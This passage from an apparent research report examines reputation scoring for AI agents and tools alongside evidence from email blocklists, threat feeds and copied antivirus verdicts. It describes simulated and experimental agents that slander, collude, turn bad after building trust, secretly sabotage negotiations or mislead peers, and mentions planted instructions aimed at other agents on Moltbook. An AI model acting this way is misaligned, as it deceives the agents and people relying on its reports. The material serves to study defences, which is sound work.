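| Ten worst ratings at once | 10 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
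| Three days after the ten | 5 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Nine days after the ten | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

One mistaken rating does little damage, as Chard and colleagues intended, and the damage fades if nobody repeats the rating. Cairn also reports a confidence level with each score.

However, the formula limits the effect of each rating but not of each reporter. It contains no term for who sent a rating or whether several ratings share a cause. If all forty booking agents gave the new currency server a zero after their timeouts, its score would fall to 0.06. Reporters also choose the weight of their own ratings, so a slanderer can always claim to have used the tool.

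Rapid forgetting offers little protection to tools with few users. Suppose a tool has received one perfect rating a day for years. Its old ratings have almost no weight left, so it scores only 0.72 just after the latest one. Nine false zeros at once would push it below 0.4, while a tool with 20 perfect ratings from the same day would need 32 to fall that far.

### Cairn under simulated attack

To test the scoring, Chard and colleagues simulated agents that choose a peer, ask it for an answer and rate it. Some agents always answered correctly, some failed at random and some always answered wrongly. Slanderers answered wrongly and rated every peer 0. Colluders answered correctly only for members of their own group, praised those members and rated everyone else 0. Camouflaged agents behaved well at first and then turned bad. The results are averages over 100 runs. The simulation used 5 instead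 of 3 as the constant in the confidence formula, so scores moved a little more slowly than they would with Cairn's defaults.

The scoring worked well against random failures. Final scores differed from the agents' true accuracy by an average of 0.017. The scoring also caught 95% of the agents that turned bad within the simulated period, and it caught the rest in longer runs.

Slander had almost no effect while slanderers were a minority, because honest ratings outweighed theirs. As their numbers approached those of honest raters, the false positive rate rose from near zero to nearly 100%. The change is sudden because, under the formula, an honest agent with many ratings has a score close to the share of its raters who are honest. It scores about 0.6 with 40% slanderers and about 0.4 with 60%, so nearly all honest agents fall below a cutoff of 0.5 when slanderers reach about half of the raters.

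A real slanderer might need far fewer accomplices than the simulated ones, which attacked everyone. A company that wanted to remove one competitor could target only that competitor's tool, and would then need to outnumber only the tool's recent raters, who might be few. None of the simulated agents created extra identities or returned under new names, although agents on live platforms have already made Sybil accounts.

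### When exclusion stops the evidence

Chard and colleagues also varied how agents used the scores. They used F1 to measure how well the system identified liars, which in this study were agents that always answered wrongly. F1 combines the share of flagged agents that were liars with the share of liars that the system flagged, and a perfect result is 1.

F1 was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random, 0.94 when they favoured highly rated peers but sometimes tried others, and 0.07 when they refused every peer with a score below 0.5 or a confidence below 0.2. Under the last rule, agents stopped calling low-rated peers, so those peers received no new ratings and their old ones faded.

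F1 measures how well the pooled ratings identify liars, but it is a poor guide to how much harm they do. A liar that nobody calls can't give anyone a wrong answer, so strict refusal may protect agents even as the evidence behind it fades. Losing evidence is a more serious problem for an honest tool that was falsely listed. If a tool has received only bad ratings, forgetting old ratings raises its score towards 0.5 but never reaches it. With a cutoff of 0.5, the tool stays excluded until an agent breaks the rule and tries it.

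A lower cutoff allows recovery. If agents refuse tools below 0.4, the tool with ten false zeros becomes usable again after about seven days. But a slanderer could prevent this by filing four more evenly spaced zeros a week, since no satisfied users would remain to contradict them.

Forgetting also readmits bad agents. In the simulation, agents that had turned bad received little traffic, their scores drifted back towards neutral, and they attracted calls again until new ratings exposed them. Agents that save scores may also miss a recovery. Cairn calculates the fading when an agent looks up a tool, so a saved score of 0.18 stays at 0.18 until the agent looks the tool up again.

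### Warnings that searches miss

Agents can also describe a task to Cairn and ask for suitable tools. Cairn compares the description with the reasons that earlier raters wrote. Chard and colleagues tested this search on 218 tools and data sources. For each of 894 recorded tasks, they checked whether the search returned the tool that the agent had used.

The right tool was among the top five results 65% of the time. The rate was 34% for tools with mostly negative ratings and 72% for the others. The researchers attribute this gap to wording, since accounts of failure resemble a task description less than accounts of success do. Leaving a bad tool out of suggestions is often desirable, but an agent that has already heard of the tool elsewhere might take its absence to mean that it has no bad ratings. Such an agent needs to look up the tool by name, which always returns the score.

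### Karma and judged quality on Moltbook

Cairn's field study used Moltbook, the social platform for agents. Chard and colleagues had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. They compared the ratings with karma, the platform's measure of popularity.

Karma and ratings were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. Agents with poor ratings had a median karma of 117, and those with good ratings had 116. An agent that used karma to decide whom to trust would have learned almost nothing about the quality of what others wrote. About 10% of agents had average ratings below 0.35, mostly for low-effort comments and self-promotion. The model also flagged 18 attempts to plant instructions for other agents.

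It is less certain that the model's ratings measured trustworthiness. A second model, Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the comments and mostly agreed with the first (correlation 0.85), but two language models can share preferences, and nobody checked the ratings against how the agents behaved elsewhere. Cairn's own scores would have separated the agents much less than the raw ratings did. Each comment counted at half weight, so three reviews could move an agent's score from 0.50 to only 0.43 or 0.57.

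### Giving direct experience more weight

An agent that has used a tool itself could limit the effect of false reports by trusting its own experience more. Kamvar and colleagues suggested doing this by averaging the agent's own trust in a member with the network's trust, using fixed weights. If the network's trust has a weight of one half, no number of false reports can control more than half of the result.

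*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible method. Each agent checks its peers' messages and keeps its own beta score for each peer. It accepts another agent's report if the report is close enough to its current estimate or comes from an agent that has earned its trust. It then adds the report's evidence at a reduced weight.

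The researchers say that second-hand reports can't overwhelm direct experience, but their formula reduces the weight of each report separately and doesn't cap the total. Suppose an agent has had nine good experiences with a peer, and five trusted agents each claim 20 bad ones. Even at a tenth of their weight, those claims add about ten bad experiences and outweigh the agent's own nine. To mount this attack, the five agents would first have to earn its trust, but they could do that by reporting honestly for a while.

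Li and colleagues tested their system on multiple-choice questions with some agents that deliberately gave misleading reasoning. With two honest agents and three adversarial ones, accuracy was 83.0% with the reputation scores and 33.3% without them. With five of each, accuracy was 86.3% with the scores and 53.6% without them. Unlike Cairn's scoring, the system kept working when honest agents were outnumbered, probably because each agent could judge its peers' answers for itself. The adversarial agents were told to mislead others about the questions, so the experiment tests those direct checks much more than the handling of slander.

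Direct experience also can't help an agent judge a tool it has never used. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses evidence from the current case. It combines several agents' answers to the same question, adjusting each agent's past reputation according to a small model's assessment of its current answer and how far other agents support that answer. It also caps the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model, to keep forty copies from counting as forty separate sources.

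With three malicious agents out of ten, MiniRep answered 61.95% of competition mathematics problems correctly, compared with 54.37% for the beta rule, the best of seven alternatives. Its results on other tasks were mixed. It led EigenTrust by only 0.23 percentage points on programming problems and did worse than the beta rule on one measure of emotion labelling. MiniRep also requires a reliable record of which model each agent uses. Applying it to trust reports would be harder because its agents all see the same question, while agents that report on a tool have usually called that tool at different times and for different purposes.

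### What simulated attackers leave out

The attackers in these studies mostly follow scripts. A simulated slanderer doesn't find out which cutoff its victims use and then stay just inside it, or stop when its attacks cost more than they earn. Zhang and colleagues include somewhat more realistic attackers, some that search for the most damaging wrong answer and others that build up a reputation before attacking. The experimenters still decide how many attackers there are, so their results can show when a rule fails but not how often agents will face those conditions. The results also leave open whether penalties for false reports would deter an attacker, which depends on what it stands to gain.

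The honest agents in Cairn's simulation are unrealistic too. They always know whether an answer was correct and rate it accordingly. They never mistake a slow server for a malicious one or all make the same mistake, so the near-zero false positive rate with few slanderers is a best case.

Simulated agents apply scores exactly as programmed, but language models may not. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated 20 deals in a row while one secretly tried to prevent agreement. The honest agents reported good and bad behaviour after each negotiation, and a version of the beta rule turned these reports into scores. In the main tests, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, the scores ranked the saboteur least trustworthy in more than 89% of assessments.

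Giving agents the scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of agreements. In one set of negotiations, Grok agents with beta scores reached a deal 35.5% of the time. When the researchers replayed those scores with instructions on how to use them, the rate rose to 66.0%. The same instructions made little difference to Gemini agents, even though their scores were also accurate.

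## Measurements of email and IP address blocklists

In the simulations, the experimenters chose how often reporters were wrong, but for email blocklists, researchers have measured the errors by comparing the lists with the mail that the listed addresses send. Most of these measurements predate 2025 and some of the lists no longer exist, so the rates are historical, but they still show how shared lists go wrong.

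### From a query to a rejection

Suppose a computer at the address 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server that uses a blocklist called bad.example.com. The server reverses the four parts of the address and adds the list's name, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. It then looks up that name in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns website names into addresses. If no such name exists, the address isn't on the list. If the lookup returns a value, conventionally 127.0.0.2, the address is listed. The server can then refuse the connection before it reads any message, or let the message in and count the listing toward a spam score.

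An entry can include a short text giving the reason for the listing. Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, notes that mail servers often put this text in the error they return to the sender. This gives an honest sender a chance to learn why its mail bounced, which the currency company in the earlier example did not have.

Corrections also spread easily in this design because most servers query the operator's current data. When the operator deletes an entry, these servers stop acting on it as soon as their saved answers expire. Large users that download the whole list stop only after they refresh their copy.

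### Error rates of single lists

In *Shades of Grey*, Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian tested four blocklists on live mail at a large academic network in June 2008. Over about ten days, they collected 1,074,508 delivered messages and looked up the senders on each list. They identified spam using SpamAssassin, a filter that scores messages on many features, and it classified roughly 80% of the messages as spam.

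| List | Legitimate messages blocked | Legitimate senders' addresses listed | Spam messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 0.2% | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| Spamhaus | 0.6% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| SpamCop | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| SORBS | 9.5% | 26.9% | 64.8% |

SORBS did worse than Spamhaus on every measure. NJABL almost never blocked legitimate mail, but it caught hardly any spam either.

The error rates are higher when counted by sender than by message because ten machines sent 80% of the legitimate mail. A list that omits those ten can block many small senders and still look accurate when researchers count messages. Measuring a pool's accuracy per tool call would hide harm to little-used tools in the same way. SORBS also made errors about large senders, listing six Google mail servers.

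Much of the missed spam came from addresses that sent few messages and were active only briefly. Of 67,442 outside addresses that sent spam and were on none of the lists, only 100 sent 20 or more spam messages to the network, and most were active for just a second. Such addresses leave little past behaviour on which to base a listing.

SpamAssassin also made mistakes. It missed about 5% of spam in mailboxes that people had sorted by hand. With spam at 80% of all mail, about a fifth of the messages it labeled legitimate would be spam, so some of the lists' apparent false positives were probably spam. Sinha and colleagues checked this by comparing which messages the lists blocked. The lists often blocked the same spam but rarely the same supposedly legitimate messages, which suggests that most of those blocks were real errors. However, SpamAssassin can consult blocklists itself, which weakens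 this evidence. If it did so here, it was more likely to label a message spam when the sender's address was on two lists.

### Addresses on which lists disagree

Some operators publish lists of approved senders, which can contradict blocklists. *Detecting Gray in Black and White*, by Rossow, Czerwinski and colleagues, compared four blocklists with 11,936 approved addresses from an international anti-spam company over 20 days in August 2009. On an average day, 750 of these addresses (6.3%) were also on a blocklist. Those 750 accounted for little mail, as about one in 6,300 of the 18 million daily queries to a copy of one blocklist concerned such an address.

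Disputes over an address don't always come from clerical errors. A legitimate mail server can send spam after a criminal steals a customer's password, or when it forwards all of a user's incoming mail, including spam, to another account. The largest source of disputes was a Spamhaus list of address ranges that internet providers had set aside for home customers, some of whom evidently ran legitimate mail servers.

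Rossow and colleagues then tried to settle the disputes automatically. They scored each address on clues such as whether its domain name looked like a mail server's or a home connection's, and which other lists included it. According to data from an anti-spam provider, 951 of the 1,681 disputed addresses sent more than 90% legitimate mail and 587 sent less than 20%, so the blocklists and the approved list were both often wrong. The scoring misjudged 45% of these clear cases, nearly always by classifying a legitimate sender as a spammer.

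The researchers concluded that no automatic method would work. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad, since they tried only one scoring rule and didn't tune its weights. Still, the result suggests that when an agent finds a tool on one list of approved tools and one blocklist, the tool's name and other listings may be of little help in deciding which list is right. The agent would do better to find out what the tool has done.

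### One address, many people

An IP address can have several users. Network address translation (NAT) puts many devices behind one public address at the same time, and dynamic addressing gives the same address to different customers at different times. If one customer sends spam, a blocklist can correctly list the address and still block people who did nothing wrong.

Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) looked for reused addresses on 151 public lists in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, following the lists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020. They looked for addresses with several simultaneous users by contacting participants in BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and counting how many replied from the same address. They looked for addresses that passed from one user to another by using the connection logs of small measuring devices that volunteers keep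 at home, and selecting areas where the devices got a new address about once a day.

About 60% of the lists contained at least one address with simultaneous users, and 53% contained at least one that changed hands daily. Among the 2.2 million listed addresses, the researchers found 29,700 with simultaneous users and 22,700 that changed hands daily. They detected only two users for 68.5% of the simultaneously shared addresses, and the maximum was 78. These are lower bounds, because the method counts only people who were using BitTorrent at the time.

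Entries lasted an average of nine days across all addresses, ten days for addresses shared simultaneously and three days for those that changed hands. Within two days, the lists had dropped 77.5% of the addresses that changed hands, compared with 42% of all addresses. If an address gets a new user every day, even a three-day listing blocks about two people after the offender has moved on. A few entries lasted the full 44 days of the longer observation period and may have continued beyond it.

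IP address sharing has since grown. Internet providers that are short of addresses now use carrier-grade NAT, which can put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address without telling them. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied the effects at Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries their traffic. They trained a classifier to recognise these shared addresses from their traffic, and it was right 98% of the time on test data. They then applied it to traffic from December 2024 and January 2025.

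Cloudflare's customers limited the request rate of carrier-grade addresses three times as often as that of other addresses, even though bots made up a smaller share of their traffic (7% on average, compared with 13.1%). This is probably because websites set limits per address, and a thousand ordinary users sharing an address reach the limit much sooner than one user does. Rate limits aren't blocklists, but both rest on the assumption that an address represents one user. The burden is uneven because North American and European organisations received most of the large address blocks decades ago, so providers in Africa and parts of Asia rely more on sharing. Giotsas and Fayed found the most users per address in Africa.

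Whole ranges of addresses can also change hands through leasing. In *From Scarcity to Opportunity*, Degen, Du and colleagues identified 62,944 leased ranges in early 2025, about 6% of those in use. On a cautious combination of blocklists, 0.518% of the leased ranges had at least one listed address, compared with 0.179% of similar ranges that weren't leased, which made leased ranges 2.89 times as likely to be listed. However, they were less likely than others to be on spam lists.

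Degen and colleagues found no correlation between the asking price and the number of recently expired blocklist listings among 930 IP address ranges offered for lease in February 2025. A new tenant could therefore inherit a bad record without knowing it, since a low price didn't indicate one. The researchers treated a listing as a sign of abuse, so their study can't show how many of the listings were wrong.

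When a pool of tool ratings lists a shared domain because of one bad tool, it also lists every other tool on that domain. For email, Ramanathan and colleagues suggest publishing shared IP addresses separately, so that mail servers can delay or inspect their traffic instead of refusing it. A pool of tool ratings could mark shared domains in a similar way.

### Combining lists

The earlier pooling calculation showed that requiring two independent flags can remove most false positives. Sinha and colleagues published overlap figures that can be used to try this on real lists. A server that blocked every address listed by SORBS, SpamCop or Spamhaus would have stopped 79% of the spam and about 11% of the legitimate mail. Requiring at least two of the three lists to agree would have stopped 64% of the spam and about 1% of the legitimate mail.

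The vote works much better than blocking after any single listing. But Spamhaus alone also stopped 64% of the spam and blocked only 0.6% of the legitimate mail, so adding two weaker lists and taking a vote gained nothing over using the best one. The result may overstate how well the vote works, if SpamAssassin's own use of blocklists hid some errors that two lists shared.

*RE: Spamhaus* (Snyder, 2010), a message to a mailing list for network operators, describes an operator's test from January 2010 in which adding more reputation lists soon brought little benefit. The filter caught about 81% of spam by examining content. Adding one list raised the figure to 92.36%, and three raised it to 92.99%. Using all 32 lists tested raised it only to 93.02%, while false positives rose by 112 per 10,000 messages.

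Snyder blamed the jump on one list, APEWS, which was having "a lousy month". Ramasubramanian (2010) replied that APEWS wasn't designed to keep false positives low. If a server blocks every sender that appears on any of its 32 lists, its false positive rate is at least as high as that of the worst list.

#### BLAG

A more careful way to combine lists is to remove the entries that are probably wrong for a particular network. In *BLAG*, Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu built a system that does this, and tested it with 157 public lists they collected from January to November 2016.

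BLAG gives every address a score for each blocklist. The score is 1 while the address is listed and falls gradually towards 0 after it is removed. The network using BLAG supplies a sample of senders it knows to be legitimate, and BLAG looks for other addresses with a similar pattern of scores across the lists. Film services use the same technique to predict what a viewer will like from the ratings of similar viewers.

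In one of the paper's examples, a known legitimate sender has scores of 0, 0.7 and 0.4 on three lists, and an unknown address has scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. BLAG gives the unknown address a score of 0.84, on a scale where high values mean an address is probably legitimate. With a cutoff of 0.8, BLAG removes that address from the combined list. Another address, with scores of 0.1, 0 and 0, gets 0.12 and stays on the list.

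Finally, BLAG extends many of the remaining entries to the surrounding block of 256 addresses, because malicious addresses tend to cluster. It does not extend an entry if the block contains a sender known or predicted to be legitimate.

The email test used spam senders from a public service for unwanted mail and legitimate senders from the Gmail accounts of 37 volunteers. The table gives the results for senders in the last 16 days of the test.

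| Method | Spam senders caught | Legitimate senders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Best single list | 4.7% | 0% |
| Every address listed at any time since January | 19.4% | 11% |
| BLAG without the surrounding blocks | 19.3% | 1.3% |
| BLAG with the surrounding blocks | 69.7% | 5% |

Removing doubtful entries cut the false positive rate from 11% to 1.3%, with almost no drop in the number of spam senders caught. Extending the remaining entries to neighbouring addresses then caught many more spam senders, but it also blocked 5% of legitimate senders. That might be acceptable during an attack, BLAG's intended use, but would be a poor rule for ordinary mail. In one test on traffic floods, BLAG caught 56.1% of the attacking machines and blocked 2.1% of legitimate senders. In another, it caught 6.4% of the attacking machines and blocked 0.5% of legitimate senders.

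BLAG works because a network can check the lists against its own experience. A company could do the same for tools by keeping a record of those its agents have used without trouble. The method would be less useful to an agent with no record, and an attacker who got their own tools into that record could also protect other tools with similar listings.

### Rules for running a list

Lewis and Sergeant wrote RFC 6471, the main guidelines for public blocklists, which a research group on spam approved in 2012. It is advice, not a standard, and it lets operators list whatever they like if they disclose what they list.

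Operators should publish their criteria for adding and removing entries and must follow them. For example, a list that claims to cover only one type of insecure mail server must not include an address for any other reason. Removal criteria should relate to the reason for the listing, and operators must not charge for removal, because that comes close to extortion.

Lewis and Sergeant favour automatic expiry, prompt replies and, for lists that detect abuse quickly, removal with "no questions asked". Anyone can have an address taken off such a list at once, and the list soon adds it again if the abuse continues. Limits on repeated requests keep spammers from exploiting this. Operators also must not let their own lists block emailed removal requests.

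Quick removal restores access for some offenders. In the BLAG data, 29.3% of listed addresses returned to the same list after leaving it, and 91% of those returns came within 30 days. An operator that removes entries quickly therefore needs to keep checking for new abuse.

Under the guidelines, an operator should disconnect a failed detector, delete every entry it may have created, and tell users what happened. The operator can identify those entries only if it recorded which detector produced each one. A pool of agent reports would need the same kind of record to undo the damage from forty agents with a bad time limit.

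### Lists that shut down

A blocklist can do the most damage after its operator shuts it down. Popular lists have tens of thousands of users, many of whom don't monitor the lists they use, so their servers keep sending queries after a shutdown. According to Lewis and Sergeant, several operators responded by listing the entire internet, sometimes without warning, to force administrators to remove the list from their settings. Every server that still used the list to block mail then refused all incoming mail.

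From January 2015, the Abusive Hosts Blocking List (AHBL), which had already closed to the public, returned a positive answer to every query it still received, even though the guidelines had told operators not to do this. The security company Proofpoint, which owned SORBS, shut that list down in June 2024 and emptied it. An empty list blocks nobody, but a server that depends on it loses its protection, and the server's operator may not notice.

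The same thing can happen by accident if an operator lets a list's domain name expire, because the new owner then controls the answers. Some mail software treats any returned address as a listing, so a new owner can cause false listings unintentionally, for example by pointing the domain to a web page that advertises it for sale.

Lewis and Sergeant ask operators who shut down a list to give at least a month's warning, keep the domain name indefinitely, and point queries at servers that don't exist, so that lookups time out instead of returning a false listing. Users can protect themselves with two test queries. A working list should always include 127.0.0.2 and never include 127.0.0.1. If the first is missing, the list is empty or broken, and if the second is present, the list is probably blocking everyone. An agent could run a similar test before each use of a shared list if the list's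 operator kept one test address always listed and another always unlisted.

### The operators' defence

Lewis and Sergeant defend blocklist operators by arguing that a list only publishes an opinion, and its users choose whether to act on it. The data support part of this argument. Lists differed so much in 2008 that an administrator who chose Spamhaus over SORBS would have avoided most of the harm to legitimate senders, and anyone who read about APEWS could have known what to expect from it.

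But choosing good blocklists is difficult. In the BLAG data, a few lists caused most of the errors for each of the three networks studied, but no list caused errors for all three, so a list's record on one network was a poor guide to how it would perform on another. Administrators also have many lists to monitor. The 65 network operators who answered the survey by Ramanathan and colleagues used ten public lists on average, and 59% blocked traffic directly based on a listing. People whose mail is rejected have no say in which lists the receiving network uses.

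A blocklist can do a lot of harm even if most of its listings are correct, as operators say they are. At the 2008 rates, about 94% of the messages that SORBS blocked were spam, but it also blocked nearly a tenth of all legitimate mail. The 94% figure is high mainly because four out of five messages were spam.

Malicious tools are probably much rarer than spam. If 100 of 10,000 tools were malicious and a blocklist had the error rates of SORBS, it would block about 35 malicious tools and 940 harmless ones, so 96% of its entries would be wrong. With the lower error rates of Spamhaus, it would block 64 malicious tools and 59 harmless ones, and nearly half of its entries would still be wrong.

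## Measurements of threat feeds and malware verdicts

An agent that finds the same tool on three lists needs to know whether three observers each found a problem with it, or whether one did and the other two copied the entry. Researchers have asked the same question about threat feeds and about antivirus engines, the programs that check whether a file is malicious. Threat feeds share few entries, and it is hard to tell why those entries overlap. For antivirus engines, experiments with harmless files give much clearer evidence that companies copied each other's mistakes.

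### Overlap between threat feeds

In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of malicious files from December 2017 to July 2018. Their sources included public lists, a paid service and a closed exchange run by Facebook. They sorted the address feeds into six types of threat, including spam, password guessing and scanning (probing many computers for weaknesses).

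The largest scanning feed listed 425,967 addresses over the period and the smallest 1,572. Most addresses appeared in only one feed of their type. The share was 73% for scanning feeds, 88% for password-guessing feeds, and more than 97% for the other four categories. Data from 2016 showed a similar pattern.

A rule that required two feeds to agree would therefore discard nearly everything in most categories. The two-flag rule worked well in the earlier calculation because all ten checkers examined every tool, whereas each feed covers only a small part of the internet. Li and colleagues estimated this coverage with a network telescope, a block of 16 million mostly unused addresses that records any computer that tries to contact them. In three months it recorded 20.7 million scanning computers, and all the scanning feeds together listed 1.7% of them. Even among the more active scanners, the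 feeds listed only about 10%, so an address missing from every feed could easily be malicious.

With coverage this low, feeds that listed scanners independently and at random would rarely overlap. A feed of 361,004 addresses drawn at random from the 20.7 million scanners would contain less than 2% of any other feed's entries. But 29 of the 72 comparisons between scanning feeds showed an overlap above 10%. This could result from copying or from independent observation, since the busiest scanners probe almost everyone and the feeds caught a larger share of them.

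Timing might separate the two explanations, because a feed that copies should list the shared entries later. Li and colleagues found that 93% of the addresses in a small password-guessing feed, Dangerrulez, also appeared in a much larger one, Badips SSH. The larger feed listed 88% of the shared addresses first, so it can't have taken most of them from the smaller one. But the smaller feed may have copied the larger, or the larger may have detected attackers sooner because it had more contributors. The researchers saw no clear lead in their wider comparison of feed pairs, but they warn that this doesn't rule out copying, since a feed can mix copied entries with its own.

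Paid feeds raise the same problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) found that commercial vendors had few indicators in common, and that those indicators reached the second vendor's feed about a month later on average. That is long enough for the second vendor to have copied the entry or found the threat itself. In interviews, 14 security professionals who used paid feeds were less bothered by poor coverage than expected and seemed to care more about saving their analysts' time.

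The telescope, which monitors unused addresses, is a better check on a feed than a second feed is, because it collects its own data by a known method. About 85% of the addresses in the scanning feeds also appeared in the telescope's data, which corroborates those entries. For one feed the figure was only 8%, but the rest of its entries could still be correct, because an attacker who chooses targets carefully has no reason to probe unused addresses.

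### Wrong and outdated entries

Nobody has a complete record of which addresses are malicious, so Li and colleagues counted only entries that were almost certainly mistakes or would cause obvious disruption. They found that 33 of the 47 feeds contained addresses that were unreachable when the feed added them, so no computer at those addresses could have tried to log in anywhere. But some feeds may include unreachable addresses on purpose, because criminals own them and could start using them later. That probably explains one spam feed in which 79% of new entries were unreachable.

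Twelve feeds listed addresses reserved for uses such as private networks and testing, which should never appear on the public internet. Twenty-one feeds listed addresses of popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. The paid service's malware feed also contained 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks, which deliver pages for many unrelated websites from the same machines. These addresses made up 1.6% of the entries the feed added during the study, but blocking just one could cut off many harmless sites.

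These counts are minimums, since the method can't detect a false listing of a small company's server. A pool of tool reports could similarly hold back any entry that names a widely used service until someone has reviewed it. This would protect well-known tools much better than obscure ones, such as the currency converter in the earlier example.

Delay causes errors too. In typical scanning feeds, the median delay between when the telescope first detected an address and when the feed listed it was one to three days. By then, an address that changes hands daily has a new user. File feeds can be much slower, because a malicious file stays malicious. In one file feed, a quarter of the entries arrived at least 1,680 days after someone first submitted the file to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with more than 70 antivirus engines.

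Entries can also stay on a blocklist after the threat has gone. In *Paint it Black*, Kührer, Rossow and Holz followed 15 public lists of malware domains for up to 832 days and also queried four lists run by antivirus companies. On more than half of the lists they analysed, between 40% and 85% of the domains were unregistered. At one point the public lists contained 158,648 domains, but only 33,121 returned a page they could analyse. At least 5,363 of those pages were placeholders filled with advertisements.

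Not all of these entries were out of date. Some malware generates long series of domain names that its makers may register later, and a list can block those names in advance. An active server that controls malware may also return an error to an ordinary visitor. But anyone who later registers a listed name for a legitimate purpose inherits its bad record, like the tenant of a leased address range.

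The lists differed greatly in how often they removed entries, as these four examples from Kührer and colleagues show.

| List | Days observed | Domains removed | Domains still listed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malc0de | 832 | 20,135 | 2,121 |
| MW-Domains | 832 | 37,490 | 23,396 |
| Shallalist | 320 | 48 | 20,677 |
| UrlBlacklist | 824 | 281 | 127,745 |

UrlBlacklist combined user submissions with entries from other lists, and it removed about 0.2% of its domains in more than two years. A list that imports other lists' entries but ignores their removals would have a similarly low removal rate.

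Some listed addresses belonged to defenders. Security organisations often take control of a malicious domain and point it at their own server, called a sinkhole, so that infected computers contact that server instead of the criminals. Kührer and colleagues found 106 previously unknown sinkholes in the list data. An entry for the domain can still be useful, since a computer that contacts it is probably infected, but an entry that presents the sinkhole's address as an attacker's is wrong. A machine can't distinguish these two kinds of entry by the label "malicious" alone. Li and colleagues found that many entries in the feeds they studied had no description beyond "malicious" or "suspicious".

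Despite all these entries, the public lists together contained less than 20% of the malicious domains for most of the common malware families. The antivirus companies' lists did much better.

### Copied verdicts on harmless files

When two threat feeds agree, both may have seen a real attack. An experimenter can rule out that explanation by planting a false verdict. If one antivirus company marks a harmless file as malicious and others then do the same, their agreement can't come from detecting real malware.

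In 2009, a German computer magazine made a clean file, asked the antivirus company Kaspersky to mark it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal, which shares suspicious files and the engines' verdicts with security companies. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged the file, according to Kaspersky analyst Kalkuhl (2010).

In a larger test, Kaspersky then created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies had flagged files too. However, ESET's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) reports that several companies flagged only one or two of the files, and that one flagged them all but only as "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. ESET was a competitor that hadn't flagged any of the files, so it had no need to excuse itself. Some engines may also have flagged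 a file because their own rules were too sensitive, so the test supports a count of at most 14 copiers.

Panda Security, an antivirus company, published a harmless file that its servers deliberately reported as malicious so that customers could check their connection to them. The company's *Automated False Positives* uses the file as evidence that copied verdicts affected the whole industry, including Kaspersky.

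Kalkuhl blamed the way reviewers tested antivirus products. If a reviewer builds a test from files that several engines already flag, a company that correctly clears one of those files loses marks, so copying the other engines is safer than correctly disagreeing with them. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement from Kaspersky and ESET, Kalkuhl and Harley recommended running fewer, properly checked files and watching what each product did. A pool that rewards agents for agreeing with other reporters would give them the same reason to copy.

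Engines can make the same mistake without copying each other, for example when one company licenses another's engine and two product names stand for a single check. In *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded VirusTotal's verdicts on more than 14,000 files every day for a year to study how the verdicts changed. Because engines often disagree and change their verdicts, researchers who rely on VirusTotal usually combine the results, such as by calling a file malicious if at least a set number of engines flag it.

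Zhu, Shi and colleagues tested these methods in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. Using a threshold made the labels more stable, but a badly chosen threshold caused errors. Some groups of engines gave such strongly correlated verdicts that the researchers advised against treating them as independent. Hand-picking a few trusted engines didn't reliably solve the problem.

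This also makes VirusTotal a doubtful standard for judging other lists. Li and colleagues used it to check their eight file feeds, and in four of them, over half of the files had flags from more than 20 engines. That agreement is reassuring, but it may represent far fewer than 20 separate examinations. The lack of a flag is ambiguous too. About half of the files they sampled from Facebook's feed had no flags, and these could be false positives or threats aimed at Facebook's users that antivirus companies had never studied. More than a thousand files in the feed also appeared in catalogues of known software, but they made up only about 0.1% of its entries.

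### The allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious accusation from former Kaspersky employees, who said the company had secretly tricked its rivals into treating legitimate files as malicious. Schneier's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* quotes their account that Kaspersky anonymously submitted doctored versions of common files so that competing products would also flag the originals. They said the aim was to make rivals delete or disable files that their own customers needed, and that Microsoft was one target because many smaller companies followed its verdicts.

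According to a Reuters story reprinted by Lincoln Daily News, the dispute began with Kaspersky's complaints in 2010 that competitors were copying its work. Kaspersky denied having run a campaign to trip up competitors with fake malware. In a statement quoted in *Kaspersky Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Trip Up Competitors*, it described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with useless files. It said it had made the experiment public and given the samples to journalists.

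In 2012 and 2013, an unknown party planted false positives by altering legitimate files and submitting them to VirusTotal, and antivirus products began flagging legitimate software. The accusation that Kaspersky was responsible rests on anonymous sources and remains unproven. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* notes that Kaspersky's own products were among those affected. This fits the company's claim that it was a victim but doesn't prove it, since an attacker's own products can pick up its false reports once they circulate.

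Whoever was responsible, customers received an anonymous party's false evidence as a verdict from an antivirus company they trusted. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent similarly passed a stranger's lie on to a mailing list.

### Correcting a false flag

A mistaken flag can disappear quickly when its publisher notices it. On 31 January 2009, Google's search engine warned users that every site in its results might harm their computers. Google explained the same day that someone had mistakenly added a single slash to its list of dangerous sites, and its software treated the slash as matching every web address. Engineers restored the earlier version of the list. Updates reached Google's servers in stages, and each user saw the false warnings for about 40 minutes.

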